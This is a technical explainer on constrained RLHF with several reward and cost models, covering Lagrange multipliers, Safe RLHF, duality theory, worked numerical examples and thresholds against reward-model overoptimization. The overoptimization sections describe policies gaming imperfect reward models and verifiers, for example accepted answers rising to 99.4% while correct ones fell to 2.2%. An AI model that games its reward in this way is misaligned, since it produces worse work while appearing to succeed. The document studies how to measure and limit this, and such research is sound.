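# Constraints on multiple reward and cost models in language-model RLHF

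## Reward models, cost models and constraints in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict those comparisons, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well with the second model. Constrained RLHF uses several such scoring models. The language model maximizes one score, usually for helpfulness, while keeping each of the others, such as a score for harmfulness, within a limit on average. As in other constrained optimization, a variable weight called a Lagrange multiplier enforces each limit.

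### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most later work builds on the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on pairs taken from each ranking. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026, gives the same three steps and adds that RLHF is now only one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

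A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to human choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. This loss is large when the rejected response scores higher and close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher.

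The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward model of this kind has no natural zero, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, which is just a convention. The choice of zero doesn't matter when the only aim is to raise the score, but it does when someone wants to limit a score.

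For the reinforcement-learning step, the language model is a policy $\pi$: given a prompt, it defines a probability for every possible response. Maximizing the reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment and a high enough score can go with worse text (overoptimization). An early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the objective has kept that shape:

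$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the language model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026. Much of the work on constraints uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and makes the better-than-expected ones more likely, while capping how much a single update can gain from changing their probabilities.

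### Why one score becomes several

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a single score using a request for help in becoming a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other gives a well-organized list of some preparations. The list is more helpful but also more harmful than the refusal, so an annotator who can state only one overall preference has to decide privately how much helpfulness is worth how much harm. Annotators seem to decide this differently. In the paper's 2024 conference version, they agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference, a modest gap in the expected direction.

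There are other reasons for splitting the score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that a single reward function also hides differences between groups of people. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, favour splitting partly for practical reasons: with a separate model for each aspect of quality, developers can measure behaviour more finely and can retrain or replace one model without changing the others.

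The components then have to be combined into one training signal, usually by scalarization, a weighted sum with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that finding the weights takes a search over many training runs, and that the sum doesn't show which component changed. They also argue that the best weights depend on how long training lasts, because each component stops being a good guide to quality at a different score, and a longer run carries more of them past that point. They tested this last claim on GPT-2, with dialogue data and two component scores. They tuned both the fixed weights and a constrained method for runs of 128,000 steps, then trained each for three times as long. The constrained method held up better, but with one small model and three random seeds, the experiment is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

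A fixed weight has a further drawback that tuning cannot remove. It sets a trade-off between reward and harm, not a level of harm. With a weight of 2 on harmfulness, reducing harm by one point counts as much as raising reward by two. The developer finds out how harmful the model is only after training, and the result changes with the base model, the prompts or the scale of the reward model. A developer who has a view about the acceptable level of harm would rather specify that level.

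### Limits in place of weights

A Markov decision process is the standard description of reinforcement learning: an agent moves between states by taking actions, and collects reward along the way. A constrained Markov decision process adds a set of cost functions, each with a threshold, and its solution is the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep every expected cost within its threshold. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. The learned scores apply to the finished response, so the costs reduce to averages over prompts and whole responses. With $k$ cost models $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and thresholds $d_1, \dots, d_k$, the problem is

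$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i(x,y)] \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,k.$$

The model should be as helpful as possible without straying far from the reference model, and its average score for each kind of harm must stay at or below that harm's limit. Some papers use the opposite sign. Huang and colleagues require safety scores to reach a minimum, as do Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Multiplying such a score and its threshold by minus one gives the form above.

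Gradient methods handle a hard limit badly, so nearly all of this work turns the limits into penalties of adjustable size. Each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and the Lagrangian collects everything in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \big(\mathbb{E}[c_i] - d_i\big).$$

The policy maximizes $L$ while the multipliers minimize it. If the average of cost $i$ is above its threshold, the bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda_i$ lowers $L$ without bound, so a policy that breaks a limit cannot be a solution. If the average is below the threshold, the bracket is negative and the minimizing choice is $\lambda_i = 0$, so the limit adds no penalty.

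In practice the two sides take turns, which is primal-dual training. With the multipliers held still, the thresholds are constants and drop out, and the policy update is ordinary RLHF on the combined score $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. With the policy held still, the trainer estimates the average of each cost on fresh responses and updates

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c_i] - d_i)\big),$$

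where $\alpha$ is a step size. Take $\lambda_i = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a threshold of 0. An average cost of 2 raises the multiplier to 1.2, and the next policy update counts that harm more heavily. An average cost of −3 would have lowered it to 0.7. The $\max$ is the projection, and it matters: from a starting value of 0.2, the same −3 would take the multiplier to −0.1, which amounts to paying the policy for harm. Huang and colleagues criticize an earlier method for leaving the projection out, because it may then solve a different problem from the one its designers wrote down.

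So the objective still has weights, but they are learned during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots this process for a single cost. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls once the cost has dropped below it. This adjustment lags behind the changing policy, which is a weakness. Li and colleagues show with a textbook example that plain alternating updates can circle the solution without settling on it, even where the average over all the iterates converges. This is a problem because developers deploy the last iterate rather than the average.

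### Safe RLHF, the case of one cost

Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied this approach to language models in October 2023, in what they believed was the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. Their method uses one reward model, one cost model and one multiplier.

Annotators first labeled each prompt-response pair as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of a list of harm categories. They then compared two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two questions as independent. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

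The cost model needed something more, because a threshold is useless on a scale without a zero. The team gave it this loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w\, c(x,y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l\, c(x,y_l))\big].$$

The left-hand term is the usual pairwise loss, except that the "winner" $y_w$ is the more harmful response, so higher scores mean more harm. The right-hand term uses the safe/unsafe labels, with $s = +1$ for a harmful response and $s = -1$ for a harmless one. It pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below zero. One can read it as a further set of Bradley-Terry comparisons, between each response and an imaginary one on the border of safety with a cost of zero.

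The sign term makes the cost model much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the first round's data without it, the model ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but got only 55.4% of the safety labels right, not much better than chance. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no cut-off would have separated them. With the sign term, the first-round model ranked 74.5% of pairs and classified 95.6% of responses correctly. Classification accuracy fell to around 85% in the two later rounds, after the team had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

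Safe RLHF aims for every response to have a cost of at most zero during training. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so the paper limits the average cost instead, with an adjustable threshold set to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. PPO uses separate scores for reward and cost. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost score from the reward score and divides the result by $1 + \lambda$, which keeps the combined signal from growing with $\lambda$.

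The implementation differs from the textbook version in two ways. First, it uses a moving average of recent costs to update the logarithm of $\lambda$ rather than $\lambda$ itself. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive without projection, but the size of each change then depends on the multiplier's current value, so a multiplier that has shrunk to nearly zero recovers slowly. Second, the KL penalty enters both the reward and the cost. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, the penalty keeps its weight $\beta$ after the division by $1 + \lambda$, while the weight on the reward shrinks. Raising $\lambda$ therefore gives harm more weight and also holds the policy closer to the reference model relative to the reward.

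Over three rounds, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also judged the final model more helpful. These gains can't all be credited to the multiplier, because each round also added new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. Even with the constraint, the team had to watch for overoptimization, so they compared checkpoints within each run and kept one from before the scores became unreliable.

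*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this formulation as the standard constrained objective and reuses the Peking group's reward and cost models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several variants, including one that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee and another that uses a supervised loss instead of reinforcement learning.

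### More than one cost

Going from one cost to $k$ only adds terms to the sum in the Lagrangian, though each new cost model needs its own labels, zero point and threshold. The system's behaviour changes more. With one cost, a single multiplier sets the balance between reward and harm, and it rises when the cost is too high. With several, each multiplier's update uses only its own cost, but the policy trains on all of them together, so raising one multiplier shifts the policy and therefore the average of every other cost. It also becomes harder to tell whether the problem has a solution. Huang and colleagues have to assume that some policy meets all the constraints at once with some margin. Two thresholds may each be achievable alone but not together, in which case at least one multiplier keeps growing for as long as training runs.

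## What the multipliers do when there are several constraints

For fixed values of the multipliers, the best policy has an explicit formula, and it looks the same for one cost as for twenty. Write $s_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(x,y)$ for the combined score. For each prompt, the policy has to maximize its average combined score minus the KL penalty, and that quantity can take a more useful form:

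$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s_\lambda] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda),$$

where

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\!\big(s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big)\big].$$

The number $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and doesn't depend on $\pi$. The last KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only best policy.

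The formula reweights the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and shrinks exponentially with each cost. Raising $\lambda_i$ by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of a response, relative to one with the same reward and other costs but one unit less of cost $i$, by $e^{-\delta/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a value that Huang and colleagues use, raising the multiplier by only 0.1 cuts those odds to 37% of what they were. A weak KL penalty therefore makes the policy very sensitive to the multipliers. But no finite multiplier reduces a response's probability to zero.

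### The dual function

Putting $\pi_\lambda$ back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, the best penalized value for each choice of multipliers. Huang and colleagues derive it for any number of constraints. They state each limit as a safety margin over the reference model; in terms of costs and thresholds, their result is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i d_i.$$

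Evaluating this formula requires only responses from the reference model and their scores, not a trained policy. It has $k$ unknowns, regardless of the language model's size.

Its derivative with respect to one multiplier is the slack in that constraint:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \lambda_i} = d_i - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c_i].$$

If cost $i$ averages 0.5 under $\pi_\lambda$ and its threshold is 0.2, the derivative is −0.3, so raising $\lambda_i$ lowers $D$. Gradient descent on $D$, with negative multipliers reset to zero, is exactly the multiplier update of primal-dual training if the average cost is measured under $\pi_\lambda$, the policy that is optimal for the current multipliers. A half-trained policy gives a different average, so the step may go in the wrong direction.

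The dual function $D$ is also convex, because it is the maximum over policies of the Lagrangian, which is linear in the multipliers for any fixed policy. A search for the minimum of $D$ therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

### When the dual gives the true optimum

Let $F(\pi)$ be the original objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, and let $F^*$ be its highest value among policies that satisfy every constraint. Any such policy has non-negative slack in each constraint, so its Lagrangian is at least $F(\pi)$ when the multipliers are non-negative. Therefore, $D(\lambda) \ge F^*$ for all such multipliers. Strong duality holds when the lowest of these upper bounds is exact, meaning $D(\lambda^*) = F^*$ at the minimizing $\lambda^*$.

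Huang and colleagues derive strong duality from two conditions. The first is convexity, which holds if a policy can be any distribution over responses, because a mixture of two policies is then also a policy, the average costs are linear in the policy, and the objective is concave. The second is the Slater condition, which requires some policy to keep every average cost strictly below its threshold.

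The need for a strict margin is easiest to see from the size of the multipliers. Suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ leaves a slack of at least $\xi$ in every constraint. Then $D(\lambda) \ge F(\bar\pi) + \xi \sum_i \lambda_i$, and setting $\lambda = \lambda^*$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i^* \le \frac{F^* - F(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

The multipliers stay moderate if a single policy can satisfy all $k$ constraints with a comfortable margin. If the margin is thin, the multipliers can be very large, and if there is no margin, they may have no finite solution.

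Strong duality has two further consequences. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limits, then

$$F^* = D(\lambda^*) \ge F(\pi^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i^*\big(d_i - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c_i]\big) \ge F^*.$$

The two ends are equal, so everything in between must be equal too, which has two consequences. First, $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, so $\pi^* = \pi_{\lambda^*}$, and knowing the optimal multipliers is enough to write down the optimal policy. Second, every term in the sum is zero, so each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero (complementary slackness).

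### Four responses and two costs

A small example with one prompt and four possible responses can be solved exactly. The responses are equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta = 1$. Each response may carry either of two harms, and each harm adds one point of reward. Both thresholds are 0.2.

| Costs $(c_1, c_2)$ | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, no limits | Best policy, both thresholds 0.2 |
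|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 25% | 7% | 64% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 25% | 53% | 4% |

The combined score of a response is $(1-\lambda_1)c_1 + (1-\lambda_2)c_2$. It splits into one part for each harm, so under $\pi_\lambda$ the two harms occur independently, harm $i$ with probability $\sigma(1-\lambda_i)$. Without limits that probability is 0.73. Bringing it down to 0.2 requires $1 - \lambda_i = \mathrm{logit}(0.2)$, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$ is the inverse of $\sigma$. Hence

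$$\lambda_1^* = \lambda_2^* = 1 - \mathrm{logit}(0.2) = 1 + \log 4 \approx 2.39.$$

The constrained policy has an average reward of 0.4 and a KL divergence of about 0.385 from the reference model, so $F^*$ is about 0.0145. The dual function has the same value at these multipliers, as strong duality requires. Without the limits, the optimum would be 1.24. The response with both harms still has a probability of 4% under the limits, because the thresholds restrict averages and don't rule out any particular response.

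The Slater condition holds because always giving the harmless response leaves a slack of 0.2 in both constraints. That policy scores −1.39, all from the KL penalty, so by the bound above the multipliers sum to at most 7.0. Their actual sum is 4.77. If both thresholds were 0, only the harmless response would be permissible and there would be no slack. The problem would still have a solution, but no finite multipliers would produce it, because $1 - \mathrm{logit}(p)$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

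Raising the second threshold to 0.8 illustrates complementary slackness. Even with no penalty, the second harm occurs only 73% of the time, so the limit has no effect and its multiplier is zero. The formula $1 - \mathrm{logit}(0.8)$ would give −0.39, which the projection resets to zero. In the degenerate case, a threshold of exactly 0.73, the constraint holds with equality and the multiplier is still zero.

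### Multipliers as prices

A multiplier is also the rate at which the optimum improves as its threshold loosens. Thresholds enter the dual function only through $\sum_i \lambda_i d_i$. If they change from $d$ to $d'$, the old multipliers still give an upper bound on the new optimum:

$$F^*(d') \le F^*(d) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i^*(d'_i - d_i).$$

If the multipliers are unique, the two sides are nearly equal for small changes, so $\lambda_i^*$ is the gain per unit by which threshold $i$ is relaxed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the multiplier as a shadow price for harmfulness, using the economists' term.

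In the example, relaxing one threshold from 0.2 to 0.21 should raise the optimum by about $0.01 \times 2.39$, or 0.024. The exact gain is 0.0236. This estimate becomes less accurate over larger changes, and the inequality shows that it overstates the gain from relaxing a limit and understates the loss from tightening one. Lowering one threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the optimum by 0.275, compared with an estimated 0.239. The other multiplier stays at 2.39 throughout only because the two harms are independent in this example. They generally wouldn't be if the reference probabilities were unequal.

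Only part of the multiplier is the helpfulness a developer gives up to avoid a unit of harm, and the rest comes from the KL term. Of the 2.39, 1 is reward and 1.39 is relief from the KL penalty, since the reference model produces each harm half the time and holding it to 20% means moving away from that model. For general $\beta$ the multiplier is $1 + 1.39\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it is only 1.14, with the same harms, rewards and thresholds. The multiplier also depends on the cost model's units. Doubling every score of a cost model, along with its threshold, leaves the problem unchanged but halves the multiplier. A multiplier of 3 on privacy and 1 on violence therefore doesn't show that protecting privacy sacrifices more of the objective, unless the two cost models share a scale.

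### Three ways to find the multipliers

Real problems can't be reduced to a table of four responses, so a training procedure has to find $\lambda^*$ numerically. Li and colleagues treat existing methods as versions of the same primal-dual loop and classify them by how far they optimize the policy before updating the multipliers.

Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps on the policy between multiplier updates. This fits into a single reinforcement-learning run, and adding a constraint means scoring the same responses with one more cost model. But the average costs come from a policy that isn't yet fully optimized for the current multipliers, so the multiplier update doesn't follow the true gradient of the dual function. Huang and colleagues argue that these inaccurate gradients can lead to poor convergence.

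One remedy is to optimize the policy almost fully before each multiplier step. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) does this by alternating between maximizing the Lagrangian over the policy and descending on the multipliers. The estimated slack is then close to the real derivative of the dual function, but every multiplier step requires its own policy optimization. Huang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on one GPU to align a 7-billion-parameter model once. At that rate, ten multiplier steps would take about six days, although starting each optimization from the previous policy should shorten this.

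The distinction between these two approaches is not sharp. Li and colleagues place *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* among the methods that take a few policy steps, but its algorithm, as written, refits the policy for each new multiplier. The algorithm builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which solves the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ for the score, giving $s_\lambda = \beta \log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_\lambda$. The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so a language model can learn from preference pairs through an ordinary supervised loss, without a separate reward model.

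Constraints complicate this because people compare responses for helpfulness or for harm, not by the combined score. The method first trains one model on helpfulness comparisons. It then rearranges the formula so that the difference in cost between two responses depends only on that model, the new policy and $\lambda$, and fits the new policy to the harm comparisons. This uses less memory because it requires two trained models instead of three. The method is harder to extend to several costs, because solving for one leaves the others in the equation, and each of those would need its own model.

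The remaining approach is to solve the dual problem once, before any policy training. Huang and colleagues sample a batch of responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them with the reward model and every cost model. For a trial value of $\lambda$, response $j$ to a prompt gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(s_\lambda(x,y_j)/\beta)}{\sum_l \exp(s_\lambda(x,y_l)/\beta)}.$$

The weighted average of $c_i$ over the batch, averaged again over prompts, estimates what cost $i$ would be under $\pi_\lambda$ without training that policy. Subtracting this estimate from $d_i$ gives the derivative of $D$ with respect to $\lambda_i$. The search repeats this with new multipliers until each derivative is zero or its multiplier reaches zero. A single training run on $r - \sum_i \lambda_i^* c_i$ then produces the language model. The search can reuse the same scored responses for other thresholds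 and values of $\beta$.

When there is one cost, its average can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, so *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds the multiplier by bisection. It then skips policy training and uses the combined score to choose among sampled responses. With several costs, bisection on one number no longer works, so gradient descent has to adjust all the multipliers together. Huang and colleagues also describe a version without explicit reward or cost models, but it has to train $k+1$ language models before the final run, one for helpfulness and one for each safety property.

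Offline estimation can be unreliable because the weighted averages depend on responses that are common under $\pi_\lambda$, and the reference model may produce few of them. In the four-response example, 128 reference responses carry about as much information about the constrained policy as 69 direct samples would, by the usual formula for effective sample size. With ten independent harms of the same kind, each with a threshold of 0.2, the figure is about 6. If no reweighting of the sampled responses meets all the thresholds at once, the estimated dual has no minimum and the multipliers grow without bound, even when the real problem has a solution.

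For one constraint, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the estimated multiplier approaches the true one as the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt both grow. More prompts can't make up for too few responses to each, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues observed in practice. But the paper's bound on the error in average cost is too loose to help choose a sample size. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, multipliers up to 1 and $\beta = 1$, the term that depends on responses per prompt is about 137 for 128 responses, while the error itself can't exceed 2.

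### What changes with a neural network

Strong duality is no longer guaranteed when the policy is a neural network. The guarantee relied on a mixture of two policies also being a policy. A network can only produce the distributions that some setting of its parameters gives, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their response distributions. The dual value is still an upper bound and still convex in the multipliers, but the lowest upper bound may be higher than the best value the network can achieve within the limits. This difference is called the duality gap.

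The gap is easy to see in an extreme case of the four-response example, where a network can express only two policies. Policy A is the best policy without cost limits, with each cost averaging 0.73 and an $F$ of 1.24. Policy B produces each harm independently with probability 0.1 and has an $F$ of −0.54. Only B meets the thresholds of 0.2, so the best permissible value is −0.54. The dual function's minimum is about −0.25, with both multipliers at about 1.41, which leaves a gap of 0.28.

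At those multipliers, A and B have the same Lagrangian value, so maximizing the Lagrangian may return A, which violates both constraints. Knowing $\lambda^*$ is therefore no longer enough to recover the right policy. B has slack in both constraints although both multipliers are positive, so complementary slackness fails. The multipliers also no longer measure the gain from relaxing a threshold, since moving one from 0.2 to 0.21 gains nothing.

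A real language model can express far more than two policies, so its gap is presumably much smaller. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* derives bounds on the gap that a parameterized policy introduces. The Slater condition also becomes more demanding, and Li and colleagues have to assume that some setting of the network's parameters meets every limit by some margin. The inner step may also miss the best policy, even when optimization runs nearly to completion, because maximizing the Lagrangian over the parameters isn't a concave problem.

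The offline method is the most vulnerable to this mismatch because it computes multipliers for an unrestricted distribution and then trains a network that can only approximate that distribution. If the trained model's average costs miss their thresholds, nothing in the procedure corrects the multipliers. Methods that keep sampling from the network during training at least measure its costs. In Huang and colleagues' single-constraint experiments, the trained models came close to the predicted safety levels, so the mismatch need not be large.

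## Limiting overoptimization with a threshold on each reward model

A constraint on harm only has to keep a cost low, because less harm is always better, but a reward model for quality needs a limit to prevent overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, define overoptimization as optimizing so hard against a learned model that the true objective suffers. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

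Measuring this with people would require fresh ratings throughout training, so the OpenAI team replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

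$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$, with a height of $b\,d$. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. With $a = 1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$, so a larger reward model stayed useful for longer.

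More preference data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the reference model brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data extends the useful range of $K$ by only about 2.3.

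Overoptimization can do severe damage. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training against an imperfect automatic checker raised the share of answers it accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

The usual defense against overoptimization is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the reference model, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. KL divergence was also a poor measure of how much a policy had been optimized. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, reached its peak gold score at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did. The two methods looked far more alike when the gold score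 was plotted against the proxy score. This gives some support for stopping at a particular proxy score rather than at a particular divergence.

### Proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the score at which true quality starts to fall. Early stopping is awkward because each component model has its own proxy point, so optimizing one component may already be reducing quality while optimizing another would still improve it. They propose finding the proxy points first and then using them as thresholds.

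In the small test case, GPT-2 reads a snippet of conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues, and writes the next line. One component reward is METEOR, a formula from machine translation that compares the words, synonyms and phrasing of the model's line with those of the real next line. The other uses a classifier that sorts lines into intents such as informing, asking or directing. This reward is 1 if the model's line has the same intent as the real one and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.48 means that 48% of the lines match.

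The team used the average of six other text metrics in place of human judgment, three for overlap with the real line and three for diversity and length. They explain in an appendix that they wanted a metric for which Goodhart's law would hold against both rewards, and that they weren't trying to model human preferences. Because they chose the metric so that proxy points would exist, the existence of those points isn't a finding. The experiment can still test whether thresholds help once such points exist.

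To find the thresholds, the team trained GPT-2 on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the evaluation score during training. In each case the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then pooled the data, fitted a polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards, and took the surface's highest point, ignoring regions with little data. The thresholds in the main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

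The highest point of the surface differed from the peaks of the single-reward runs. Training on METEOR alone also changes the intent score, so each run follows one path across the surface, and that path usually misses the surface's highest point. For example, if true quality is $u + v - u^2/2 - v^2/2$ for two component scores $u$ and $v$, the best policy has $u = v = 1$. If training on $u$ alone raises $v$ half as fast, quality along that path is $1.5u - 0.625u^2$, which peaks at $u = 1.2$. If training on $v$ alone likewise peaks at 1.2, a developer who used these peaks as thresholds would overshoot. If raising either score instead lowered the other half as fast, the separate peaks would come at 0.4, and the thresholds would be far too low.

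Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, which is plausible. But they used only one pair of rewards and didn't vary how strongly the two were correlated. The separate peaks could also mislead for uncorrelated rewards, if the best level of one depends on the level of the other.

### Floors, ceilings and targets

A threshold set at a proxy point can be a floor that the average score must reach, a ceiling it must not exceed, or a target it must equal. Moskovitz and colleagues tried all three, along with a version that has no learned multipliers.

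| Method | What the policy maximizes | Limit on each component score |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Floor: at least the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the component scores | Ceiling: at most the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Target: exactly the proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the squared distance from the proxy points, with fixed weights | None |

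A ceiling on each reward model's score limits overoptimization directly, but a floor can also limit it in μ-PPO, whose objective is to minimize the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy would stay at the reference model if there were no floors. Raising the scores to meet them increases the KL divergence, so the policy should stop raising the scores once it has met every floor.

With closeness as the objective, the best policy for given multipliers $\mu_i$ has the form derived in the previous section:

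$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \mu_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

A floor only allows multipliers of zero or more, while a target also allows negative ones, which matters when the components are correlated. For example, suppose two yes-or-no scores measure whether a reply matches on wording and on intent. In the reference model, half the replies match on wording and half on intent, and a reply that matches on one matches on the other 60% of the time. Raising wording matches to 80% with the smallest possible KL divergence also raises intent matches to 56%. A floor of 50% on intent doesn't prevent this rise, because its multiplier is already zero. A target of 50% keeps intent matches at 50% by giving intent a multiplier of about −0.25, so matching the intent lowers a reply's score.

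The formula gives the same policy that ordinary KL-penalized training would produce for a weighted sum of the rewards with the right fixed weights. If the policy could be any distribution, thresholds would therefore make no new behavior possible. Their advantage would be that training finds the weights and the developer can state the aim as a score.

All-PPO has a problem that the other two constrained methods avoid. It rewards the policy for raising a score and penalizes it for raising the same score too far. Moskovitz and colleagues call such objectives "paradoxical". The net weight on component $i$ is its fixed weight minus its multiplier. Below the ceiling the net weight is positive, so the score climbs. Above the ceiling the multiplier grows until the net weight turns negative and the score falls. When the fixed weight and the multiplier cancel, little keeps the policy there.

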